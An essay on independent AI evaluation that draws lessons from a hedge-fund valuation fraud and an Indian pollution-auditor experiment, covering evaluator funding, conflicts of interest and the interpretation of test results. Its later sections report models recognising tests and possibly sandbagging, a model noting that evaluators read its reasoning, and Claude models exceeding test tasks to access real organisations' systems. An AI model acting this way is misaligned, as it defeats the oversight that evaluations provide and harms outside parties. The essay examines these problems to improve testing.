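In 2015, two of Premium Point's funds were doing badly, and large investors in one of them were asking for their money back. After each month ended, the chief executive, Anilesh Ahuja, and a portfolio manager, Amin Majidi, set a target for that month's return and pressed their traders to value the funds' holdings to match it. Majidi told one trader, "We cannot take more NAV [net asset value] hits."

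The traders first collected prices from pricing services and other brokers. Once they knew which marks they needed to reach the target, they told a friendly broker what to quote for certain bonds. In return, they promised to send trades to the broker's firm, which would earn commissions. In one text message, the broker said a trader should "chuck me a damn trade" for marking up all those bonds.

Premium Point's valuation policy set out how to combine the prices. If the firm received five or more, it dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. If it received two, three or four, it averaged them all. A trader who has already seen two prices can therefore work out what the third needs to be:

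quote needed = 3 × target price − sum of the other two prices

For one bond at the end of September 2015, the other two prices were $2.63 and $2.36. A third quote of $4.01 would have raised the average to $3.00, and the friendly broker supplied $4.00. The SEC doesn't give the traders' target for this bond, but the arithmetic shows that such a scheme requires little skill.

Premium Point distorted the honest prices too. It told investors that it valued bonds at the midpoint between the bid and the ask. When a source supplied only a bid, the firm "imputed" a midpoint by adding half of the typical spread for that whole category of bonds. Two brokers, one of them the friendly one, had put that spread at an average of $3.68, so the firm added $1.84 to each bid:

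| Source | Price supplied | Price Premium Point used |
|---|---|---|
| Small broker-dealer | $2.63 (midpoint) | $2.63 |
| Independent pricing service | $2.36 (bid) | $4.20 |
| Friendly broker | $4.00 (bid) | $5.84 |
| **Average** | **$3.00** | **$4.22** |

The friendly quote raised the average by about $0.50, and the imputed midpoints raised it by another $1.23. A spread of $3.68 made no sense for a bond worth about $2.63. The honest midpoint was only $0.27 above the honest bid, which suggests a spread of roughly $0.54.

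Using the median would have protected against the false quote but not the imputed midpoints. The median of the three original prices is $2.63, and would still be $2.63 if the friendly broker had quoted $40. But the median of the prices in the last column is $4.20, almost the same as the average. A rule for combining outside prices can't help much if the manager can adjust those prices first.

In 2011, one investor objected to a sentence in Premium Point's draft policy that allowed imputed midpoints, because they would give the firm too much discretion. Majidi deleted the sentence and the investor invested more than $100 million, but the firm went on using the method. In November 2015, a trader asked two brokers to relabel their midpoints as bids so that the firm could add half the spread to those as well.

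The scheme collapsed when Premium Point couldn't sell bonds at its own marks to pay departing investors, and the auditor began to question the valuations. According to the firm's revised figures, it had overvalued each fund by more than 14% on average at the month-ends from September 2015 to March 2016. At the end of December 2015, the overstatement was more than $50 million in one fund and $40 million in the other.

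### Do independent prices give truer values?

A fraud case shows what can go wrong but not how often, so researchers have compared large numbers of funds. Because they usually don't know the true value of a hard-to-price asset either, they look for signs that managers have influenced the reported values.

In *Hedge Funds*, Cassar and Gerakos (2011) looked for smoothing, the spreading of a gain or loss over several months. If a fund loses 10% in March, its manager might report a loss of 7% in March, 2% in April and 1% in May. The fund then looks steadier to investors than it is. In a simulation in the study's 2009 working paper version, smoothing in these proportions cut the apparent volatility of returns by 27% and raised the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return for the risk taken, by 36%.

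When a fund smooths its returns, one month's reported return helps predict the next. Cassar and Gerakos measured the correlation between consecutive months' returns in 260 hedge funds. They knew how each fund obtained its prices because investors had commissioned background checks on the funds between 2003 and 2007. In the working paper, the average correlation was 0.14 for funds that took prices from exchanges and 0.33 for funds whose managers supplied the prices. The gap was still 0.14 after controlling for the type of fund and portfolio.

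Funds that relied on dealers' quotes had the second-smoothest returns, smoother than those of funds that used models. This is surprising, because a dealer's quote looks more independent than a model. Cassar and Gerakos suggest that managers may "dealer shop", either by asking several dealers and using the most convenient quote or by requesting the quote they want, as Premium Point's traders did. Consistent with this explanation, funds with prices from dealers or managers reported fewer small losses than a smooth distribution of returns would predict, while funds with other price sources did not.

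Hiring a well-regarded auditor or administrator made no measurable difference, and neither did keeping the manager out of the NAV calculation. That makes sense if the administrator accurately adds up marks that the manager has already influenced.

These results don't prove that independent prices are more accurate. Returns can look smooth because a fund's assets rarely trade, and Cassar and Gerakos concluded that this was the main cause. The type of fund and portfolio explained 14% to 24% of the variation in smoothing, and the pricing arrangements explained another 4% to 9%. Managers also chose those arrangements, so those who wanted to smooth returns could have picked weak ones.

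Comparing different funds' marks for the same bond avoids part of this problem, because the asset is identical. Cici, Gibson and Merrick (2011), in *Missing the marks?*, did this for corporate bonds held by American mutual funds from 1995 to 2006. The marks differed more for bonds that were harder to trade and when markets were volatile, as honest disagreement would predict. But the pattern of marks also suggested smoothing, especially at funds that held hard-to-mark bonds or had ambiguous marking policies. Cici and colleagues saw little downside in making funds state their marking standards.

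In 2002, American regulators began to require dealers to report corporate bond trades to a system called TRACE, which made the prices public in stages. *Market Transparency and the Marking Precision of Bond Mutual Fund Managers* (Cici, Gibson and colleagues, 2014) compared funds' marks before and after the prices became public. For large bonds from financially strong companies, the disagreement between funds fell by 20% to 83%. This suggests that better public evidence helped even though nobody had made the funds change who priced their bonds, but a comparison of this kind can't rule out every other cause.

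Funds still price the same bonds differently. Morningstar (2021) found especially wide gaps at the end of March 2020, when markets were in turmoil, and Phillips (2025) describes a more recent study that found similar differences between exchange-traded bond funds.

Even an easily available price doesn't guarantee an honest mark. In a separate study of hedge funds' shareholdings, Cici and other co-authors found that about 7% of reported values differed from standard values based on closing prices. The differences were economically significant for about a quarter of the firms, which also tended to report smoother returns. Few of these differences can be honest disagreements about value, since anyone can look up a closing price.

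### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the outside party, then measured what happened, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied factories, and none of this research on funds has done the same.

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each factory picked its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose a client. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

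- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, and the fee was high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random 20% of the factories and measured the same pollutants again. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

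Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but measurements for the study put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as a manager might choose a mark just inside a tolerance.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most. Gujarat's regulator introduced random assignment across the state in 2015.

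This is much stronger evidence than the fund studies, because chance decided which factories got the new rules. But those factories got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the back-checks or the money.

### What AI testing could copy from Gujarat

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a pool that pays evaluators a fee set in advance. The fee needs to cover computing time as well as salaries, since an evaluator who can't afford to run long tests would depend on the developer for free computing time.

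Random assignment is harder because few groups can run a good biological or cyber evaluation, and it is impossible if only one group is qualified. Someone other than the developer could still choose the evaluator, and could choose at random where three or four groups are qualified.

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of missing it, independently of the others. A developer that hires all five and publishes only the most favorable report has a 67% chance of getting a clean one. A public register of evaluations, with an entry made before each one starts, would reveal that the other evaluations took place. Developers would also find it harder to copy Premium Point's traders, who turned to their friendly broker only after seeing the other prices.

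Back-checks would work better for AI than for factories in one way, because a developer can save the exact version of a model and let a second team repeat the tests on it, whereas a factory's emissions can change between visits. But the engineers in Gujarat measured pollution directly, while two AI teams might both fail to bring out the same skill in a model. A back-check would therefore catch careless or dishonest work more reliably than it would reveal a skill the first team missed despite careful testing.

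AI evaluators would also need checking more often than pollution auditors. If each report has a 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of having at least one checked. An evaluator who tests three models a year and misreports all of them has only a 49% chance. Since frontier models are few and the stakes are high, it would be reasonable to back-check every evaluation of a model near a capability threshold.

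Paying evaluators for accuracy is probably not worth copying. An evaluator who earned more for matching a second team's results would have a reason to use the same standard methods as that team, but outside evaluators are most useful when they try something different.

The law in Gujarat also required factories to be audited even if they disliked their assigned auditor, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can leave.

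### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators today

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically take place when a developer agrees to one or commissions and pays for it. The developer sets the terms in both cases.

Anthropic's September 2026 deal with Accenture falls into the second group. Anthropic chose the firm and pays it, but said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this, though the conflict of interest remains.

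Accenture has a second reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies launched a partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was dangerous, they might make it harder for their colleagues to sell projects that use it.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

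Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a small nonprofit might not survive losing its main funder. It had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so its business doesn't depend on one developer. However, working with both gives it a reason to avoid upsetting either, and perhaps to avoid findings that would put businesses off AI.

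METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, which avoids the most obvious problem, but Anthropic still chose to let it in. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult to achieve, since an embedded evaluator needs the developer's systems to do its work. Access also helps a group publish important findings, raise donations and recruit good staff, and a developer can take it away even if it has never paid the group anything. Premium Point likewise paid its broker no fee for quotes, but offered it future business.

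### The conditions evaluators have asked for

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, evaluators and academics published an open letter about how such arrangements should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all signing in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

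1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Developers shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Developers should bring in several organizations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the developer's board.
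4. Developers shouldn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff.

The Accenture deal seems to fail the first condition, because training 30,000 people to help clients use Claude surely counts as significant business.

The signatories accept some redactions to published results, but only through a time-limited process and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic, which can't veto METR's conclusions, comes fairly close to this standard. OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing results about models used only inside the company, which is harder to justify. The letter has no specific exception for internal models, so OpenAI would need to show that withholding each result protected one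 of these interests. However, intellectual property is a broad category, and a developer could try to use it to withhold a lot.

Some signatories have a stake in these rules because they head evaluation groups or work at METR or SecureBio, which compete, or may compete, with Accenture for this work. A rule against evaluators having other significant business with the developers they test would exclude most big consulting firms and leave more work for specialist nonprofits. The rule is still sensible, for the reason Arthur Andersen illustrates.

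A more serious weakness is that the letter lets developers choose their own evaluators. It describes what makes an evaluator suitable, but a developer could still pick the most lenient group that qualifies. Gujarat's auditors were private professionals too, and factories easily found ones who would report a reading just below the limit.

### Pooled funds and independent verification organizations

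Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was then about $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and move evaluators to a different developer after a set period.

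That would be a modest budget by current standards. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year under the Accenture deal alone. A company contributing at a rate of 0.05% would need $400 billion of capital spending a year to match that. The comparison is inexact because the Accenture money pays for building up capacity as well as for evaluations, but it suggests that developers could afford a much larger pool.

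A voluntary pool also depends on the developers' goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. A developer that received a harsh report could refuse to contribute the following year. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

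Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to make developers pay. American drug companies have paid fees towards government review of their products since 1992, and public companies fund the body that oversees their auditors. AI developers' fees would fund independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are licensed, led by experts, and check whether an AI system meets set requirements. One body, which need not be part of the government, would decide which IVOs qualify. A separately governed body would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it.

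Kalkar and colleagues call this second body a "fund administrator", but it would do a different job from the administrator of an investment fund. It wouldn't need to see the results, because it would pay evaluators for reaching agreed stages of the work, such as delivering the evidence. Evaluators would bid by submitting a testing plan. An allocation committee would check each plan for quality before comparing prices. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but could not choose a different one.

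The proposal also includes a version of Gujarat's back-checks. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto its use. Evaluators couldn't sell advice on fixing the problems they found, which would rule out a role like the one Goodfire has at OpenAI.

The proposal's main drawback is probably that the public would learn little. The full report would go to the developer and the body that approves evaluators, and to a regulator or court if the developer had to fix something. Insurers and companies that use the model would get the findings relevant to them, and anyone settling a dispute would get the parts that bear on it. The public would get only combined, anonymous findings and a short statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. METR can already publish more than that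 about Anthropic. A better scheme would pay evaluators from a central pool and still let them publish on terms like METR's.

Kalkar and colleagues summarize several American states' laws on outside evaluators. California's law, passed in September 2026, lets organizations earn official IVO status but doesn't require developers to use an IVO. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five IVOs. Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law doesn't name a body to approve them.

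Licensing evaluators doesn't settle who picks them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities. The government had designated these agencies, yet a bank that didn't get the top grade from one could try another. If ten IVOs hold licenses and each developer hires its own, developers could do the same.

A badly drafted requirement can also achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

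### Complaints about evaluators' social and ideological ties

Paying evaluators from a pool wouldn't answer every complaint about them. Curi reported in September 2026 that critics had faulted some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism. This movement seeks to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger. Critics also pointed to personal ties with developers, such as the Hugging Face investigator's marriage to Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

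METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. The timing makes it less likely that the board seat influenced the investigation, but the investigator may still have wanted good relations with OpenAI. The shortage of experts explains why the ties exist, but the ties could still do harm.

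An evaluator who is friends with a developer's staff might be too lenient, and one who strongly believes that AI is dangerous might be too quick to raise the alarm. An administrator wouldn't assume that two opposing biases cancel out, and readers of an AI evaluation shouldn't either.

For capability tests, leniency is probably the greater worry. Other teams can repeat a successful break-in, but when an evaluator reports that a model failed, readers have to trust that it tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

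Shared beliefs can still distort the choice of tests. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and think about AI risks in similar ways. They want IVOs to pay more attention to everyday harms, such as those from hiring software or AI tutors. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. Both have an interest here, since Booz Allen sells evaluations and two of Kalkar's co-authors run a testing project of the kind they recommend. But a close-knit group could easily miss the gaps they describe.

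The AI Evaluator Forum's second condition, which calls for several organizations with different expertise, is a sensible response. For a biological test, that might mean adding a team of working virologists who have never belonged to the AI safety community and letting them choose some of the tasks.

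## What can replace a market price as a check

Evaluators would be easier to believe under better rules about who chooses and pays them, but even an honest evaluator can be wrong. When a fund's valuation is wrong, a later sale usually exposes the mistake. No comparable event shows how dangerous an AI model is, which is the most serious problem with comparing AI testing to fund valuation.

### How a real transaction tests a mark

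IOSCO's draft describes backtesting as comparing an asset's value on exit with the last fair value before that, and looking for bias. Suppose a fund sold five private loans last year:

| Loan | Last mark | Sale price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.0m | $9.2m | −8.0% |
| B | $6.0m | $5.7m | −5.0% |
| C | $15.0m | $13.8m | −8.0% |
| D | $4.0m | $4.1m | +2.5% |
| E | $5.0m | $4.7m | −6.0% |
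| **Total** | **$40.0m** | **$37.5m** | **−6.25%** |

The fund should use marks from before it began negotiating, since a manager who has already heard the buyer's offer can copy it. It should also allow for changes in the market. If the fund marked loan A at the end of September, sold it in mid-November, and similar loans fell by 3% in between, an accurate mark would have led to a price of about $9.7 million, so the September mark was about 5% too high rather than 8%.

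Next, the fund looks for a pattern. Four of the five loans sold for less than their marks. If each mark was equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four low sales out of five would happen by luck about 19% of the time. At least 16 out of 20 would happen by luck only about 0.6% of the time. With a result like that, the fund would look for the cause, such as a discount rate that is too low for one type of borrower, and correct the marks of similar loans it still holds.

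Backtesting has weaknesses even in funds. A manager decides what to sell and may avoid selling the loans with the most inflated marks. A fund that urgently needs cash may accept less than fair value, which would make an accurate mark look too high.

Calibration starts from the price the fund paid for an investment. The fund works out which assumptions would have produced that price, then keeps them unless something changes. The three-year loan in the discounted cash flow example pays $8 million of interest a year. If the fund buys it for $95.0 million, that price implies a return of 10%. If government bonds yield 4% at the time, buyers want an extra 6 percentage points for the loan's risk.

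A year later, government bonds yield 5%, but the borrower's condition and buyers' wariness of risk haven't changed. The fund adds the same 6 points, discounts the two remaining payments at 11% and gets $94.9 million. A manager who used 9% would get $98.2 million, and would have to explain why buyers now want only 4 points extra. If the fund overpaid for the loan, calibration will carry that mistake into later valuations.

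### Why a model's capability has no exit price

People who disagree about a Level 3 asset's exit price are still estimating the same number. A model's dangerous capability, however, depends on who is using it, with which tools and for how long. The same model might be a great help to an expert but useless to a beginner, or succeed at a break-in with $10,000 of computing time but fail with $100. Testers can specify one set of conditions, but they can't count on a later event to show whether their answer was right.

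Later events are also one-sided evidence, whereas a sale can show that a mark was too high or too low. A successful attack that relied on a model would disprove a reassuring test result, but a year without known attacks wouldn't disprove an alarming one, because the safeguards might have worked, attackers might not have tried, or victims might not have noticed. Some sceptics of Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos Preview pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most frightening predictions, but little evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with either model.

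Testers can use older models for something like calibration. If a model from two years ago scored 30% on a test and turned out to be little help to real attackers, a new model's score of 32% is less worrying. But this works only while new models resemble old ones. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart warned that evaluators had no track record of accurate forecasts and might not get many generations of models to build one before models became dangerous.

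### What a failed attempt shows

When a test finds no dangerous ability, the elicitation may simply have failed, so a tester needs further assumptions to conclude that the model lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend those assumptions.

One assumption is that nobody can do the dangerous thing without being able to do the test task. Suppose a model fails a test that requires it to write attack software from scratch. The failure is reassuring only if a real attacker would also need to write the software from scratch. If the attacker could buy the software and ask the model how to use it, the test didn't measure the help the attacker would need.

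Another assumption is that the testers tried hard enough, and how hard they need to try depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse by customers, testers only need to get more out of the model than customers could. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to show this if they can train the model further and use a version without refusals, while customers get only monitored access. Someone who steals the model would have the testers' advantages too. If the worry is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, testers need to get close to the limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no way for testers to show that they had.

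Tests can also fail to set an upper limit on a model's capabilities because the model does too well. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find that limit quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment may well have been right, but it was based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

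### Why evaluators shouldn't average their results

Suppose three teams test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. The developer has said that a success rate of 50% or more calls for stronger safeguards. The teams get success rates of 22%, 35% and 61%.

The mean is about 39% and the median is 35%, so either would put the model comfortably below the threshold. For three marks on a bond, the median would be a sensible choice, because an honest mark can be too high or too low and the middle one is less likely to be far off. But the two lower results here don't contradict the highest one. The first team has shown that the model can complete at least 22% of the tasks, and the third has shown that it can complete at least 61%. If all three results are valid:

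capability ≥ max(22%, 35%, 61%) = 61%

The model has therefore crossed the threshold. An attacker who learned about the three methods would use the third team's.

Averaging would also reward bad testing. If the developer hired a fourth team that barely knew how to use the model and got 5%, the mean would fall to about 31%, although the model would be just as dangerous.

The best result needs to come from a realistic amount of effort. If the third team spent $2 million on computing time and the threshold is about criminals with a few thousand dollars, its 61% doesn't show what those criminals could do. It would still be relevant to a threshold about governments.

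### How the highest result can be wrong

Taking the maximum has a weakness of its own, because it picks out whichever team made the largest mistake in the upward direction. The 61% could come from a model that belongs below the threshold in at least three ways:

- **Leaked answers.** Suppose solutions to 30 of the 100 tasks were on the internet and the model saw them in training. If it completed all 30 of those and 31 of the other 70, its success rate on the tasks it hadn't seen was only about 44%.
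- **Grading errors.** Suppose an AI grader wrongly passes a quarter of failed attempts. A model that really succeeds 48% of the time will then appear to succeed 61% of the time.
- **Chance.** Suppose a model's true success rate is 45% and each team tries only 20 tasks. One team has about a 13% chance of recording 60% or more. With three teams, the chance that at least one does so is about 34%, and with ten teams it is about 75%.

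Real tests have faults like these. CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 known software flaws, asks a model to write code that makes a program crash because of a particular flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the instructions didn't make it very clear that only the named flaw counts. Leading models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts, so a grader who doesn't check which flaw caused the crash could report a nearly perfect score.

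Faults in a test can also make a model look weaker than it is. Some of the vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, another cyber test, may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 tasks are possible. If the true figure is 65%, a model that scores 61% has completed about 94% of the possible tasks.

The highest result that survives checking is therefore the best one to use. Another team should repeat the third team's method on new tasks to guard against leaks and chance, and people should grade a sample of the answers by hand. The same checks should apply to the 22% and 35% results, because a developer that hopes to stay below 50% has good reason to look for mistakes in the highest score but little reason to ask whether the first team's software was broken.

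### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a loan pays the same interest whether or not someone is valuing it. The model might recognize a test because the task is unusually tidy or resembles published tests. If it then performs worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging, its results will understate the danger.

On December 2, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

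A model that considers whether it is being tested may still perform at full ability, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are wrong. Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of a test affects a model's choices, using tools that examine the model's internal workings. It found cases where awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behavior, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic said little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a reader who doesn't know whether awareness made the model look better or worse can't adjust the results for it.

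These audits were about behavior, and a model might be more likely to hide bad behavior than a skill. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) doesn't rule out hidden skills. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger, and awareness of tests more common, than the company believes.

Experts can also explain the same good result differently. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined after an incident in one of AISI's cyber tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that they disagreed about why newer models did better. The improvement could have come from better training or from the newer models' awareness of the evaluation.

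To help separate these explanations, testers could give a model each task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as many of those signs removed as possible. If the model succeeded 40% of the time in the first version and 55% in the second, the first version would understate its capability by 15 percentage points. If it succeeded 40% of the time in both, the testers could be a little less concerned, though the model might have recognized both versions as tests.

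More realistic tests can be dangerous, however. AISI used to give models internet access in its cyber tests. In 9 of 43 runs of one test, Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models this access by default. That seems wise, but testers now need another way to make their tests convincing.

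### Mistakes that money can't repair

In the earlier example of a fund that reported a NAV of $110 million instead of $100 million, an investor who redeemed a tenth of the shares received $1 million too much. If the administrator finds the error and whoever caused it pays $1 million into the fund, the remaining investors recover their loss. One of IOSCO's thirteen proposed recommendations covered pricing errors, including how to report them and compensate investors. Compensation can arrive late or fall short, as it may have for Infinity Q's investors, but investors can still calculate how much they are owed.

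Paying into a fund cannot undo a deadly epidemic. The harm would fall mostly on people outside the company that developed the model, and could far exceed what the company could pay.

This affects how much evidence a decision-maker should want before acting. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, F the cost of restricting it if it doesn't, and M the cost of releasing it without restrictions if it does. Restricting the model is the cheaper choice on average when:

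p > F / (F + M)

In a fund, an overstatement and an understatement of the same size do equal harm, so F and M are equal and the board should risk whichever error is less likely. But if needlessly restricting an AI model would cost $200 million in lost business and lost benefits to customers, and a disaster would cost $50 billion, the developer should restrict the model when the probability of danger is above about 0.4%.

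These figures are invented, and anyone who wants to block a model can choose an M large enough to justify it, because nobody has good data to dispute the choice. The formula also leaves out partial measures, which sacrifice less than withholding a model entirely. But a neutral best estimate, which is what a fund aims for, is the wrong goal unless M is close to F.

Some AI mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add a filter within hours of learning about a danger. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, or a thief has copied it, withdrawal won't help much. Anthropic's August risk report makes a similar distinction for misaligned models inside the company, assessing reversible and irreversible threats separately.

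Under IOSCO's draft, a fund that can't work out a fair value may suspend dealing in exceptional circumstances, if local law allows it, so that nobody enters or leaves at an unfair price. American mutual funds can do this only in a few situations, such as an emergency that makes it impracticable to value their assets fairly. A developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could likewise delay the release. These measures are hard on investors who need their money and on people who would have benefited from the model, but both can end once there is better evidence.

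### Trials with people

Without a market price, testers need other ways to check their results. For biological threats, the most direct evidence probably comes from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people. With that measurement, testers don't have to guess how a score on a set of questions translates into laboratory work.

Small trials can be nearly useless, though. Suppose 25% of participants with the model complete a harmless laboratory protocol, compared with 10% of those without it. With 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −8 to +38 percentage points, so the result is consistent with both no benefit and a very large one. With 50 people in each group, the interval runs from just above 0 to about 30 points. A developer that ran the smaller trial could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift", but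 that result would mostly reflect the small sample.

An uplift trial is closer to a very careful appraisal than to a sale. Even a large trial uses a harmless substitute for the real task and volunteers who may be less determined than a terrorist. It also tests how people use the model at the time of the trial, when they may not yet have learned to use it well.

### Retests with better elicitation

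The closest equivalent to backtesting would be retesting a saved model months later with better tools and prompts. The difference between the two results would show how much the original testers missed.

Such retests could build the track record that Barnett and Thiergart found lacking. Suppose a developer retests its last eight models a year after release, and they score an average of 12 percentage points higher. When its next model gets 42% against a threshold of 50%, the developer should plan for a model that can do about 54%. This correction is based on the developer's own record instead of being fixed for every developer.

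A retest can also use tasks that didn't exist when the model finished training, so the model can't have seen the answers. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure its ability. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared within about a month, and Anthropic worked with their creators to test the model, which came first on both.

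But retests often come too late to prevent harm, and even a higher score a year later is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Retests also depend on developers keeping old models and letting people test them. Since a retest can make the original report look bad, a developer should commit to it in advance.

### What people find after release

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, carried out something like a backtest of a claim Anthropic had made in April. Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview was a leap forward at both finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in being believed, and some people suspected exaggeration. Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find and reached one conclusion about finding flaws and a different one about exploiting them.

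It combined about fifteen cyber tests into a single index of how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The review also explained why some people had thought the two models were equally good. Some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons used tests on which both models were near the maximum score, which hid the gap between them.

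The model's ability to find flaws was much harder to judge. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. More searching could explain some or all of the increase, because Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of credits for companies to search their software with the model. The May figure is about 3.6 times the baseline, so if spending on the search also rose 3.6 times, the number of flaws found per dollar did not increase.

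Users' reports on Mythos Preview were mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. The maintainers of curl, software that many people had already checked with other AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were probably already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

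This check is useful, and better than taking either Anthropic or the sceptics at their word. But several of the scores came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports, so it wasn't fully independent of the developers, which is why AISI's tests are valuable. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on one of AISI's networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. Epoch AI couldn't add that result to its index because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps completed.

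The review also tested a claim that a model was dangerous. A developer that makes such a claim invites people to look for the danger and gives them access and credits to do it. Fewer people will spend money trying to disprove a developer's claim that its model is harmless, so if that claim is false, it may take longer to be corrected.

### Incident records

An accident or attack can leave little doubt that a model has a capability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models were taking part in cyber evaluations and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were set up incorrectly. Because the systems were real, the break-ins demonstrate more than an ability to solve puzzles.

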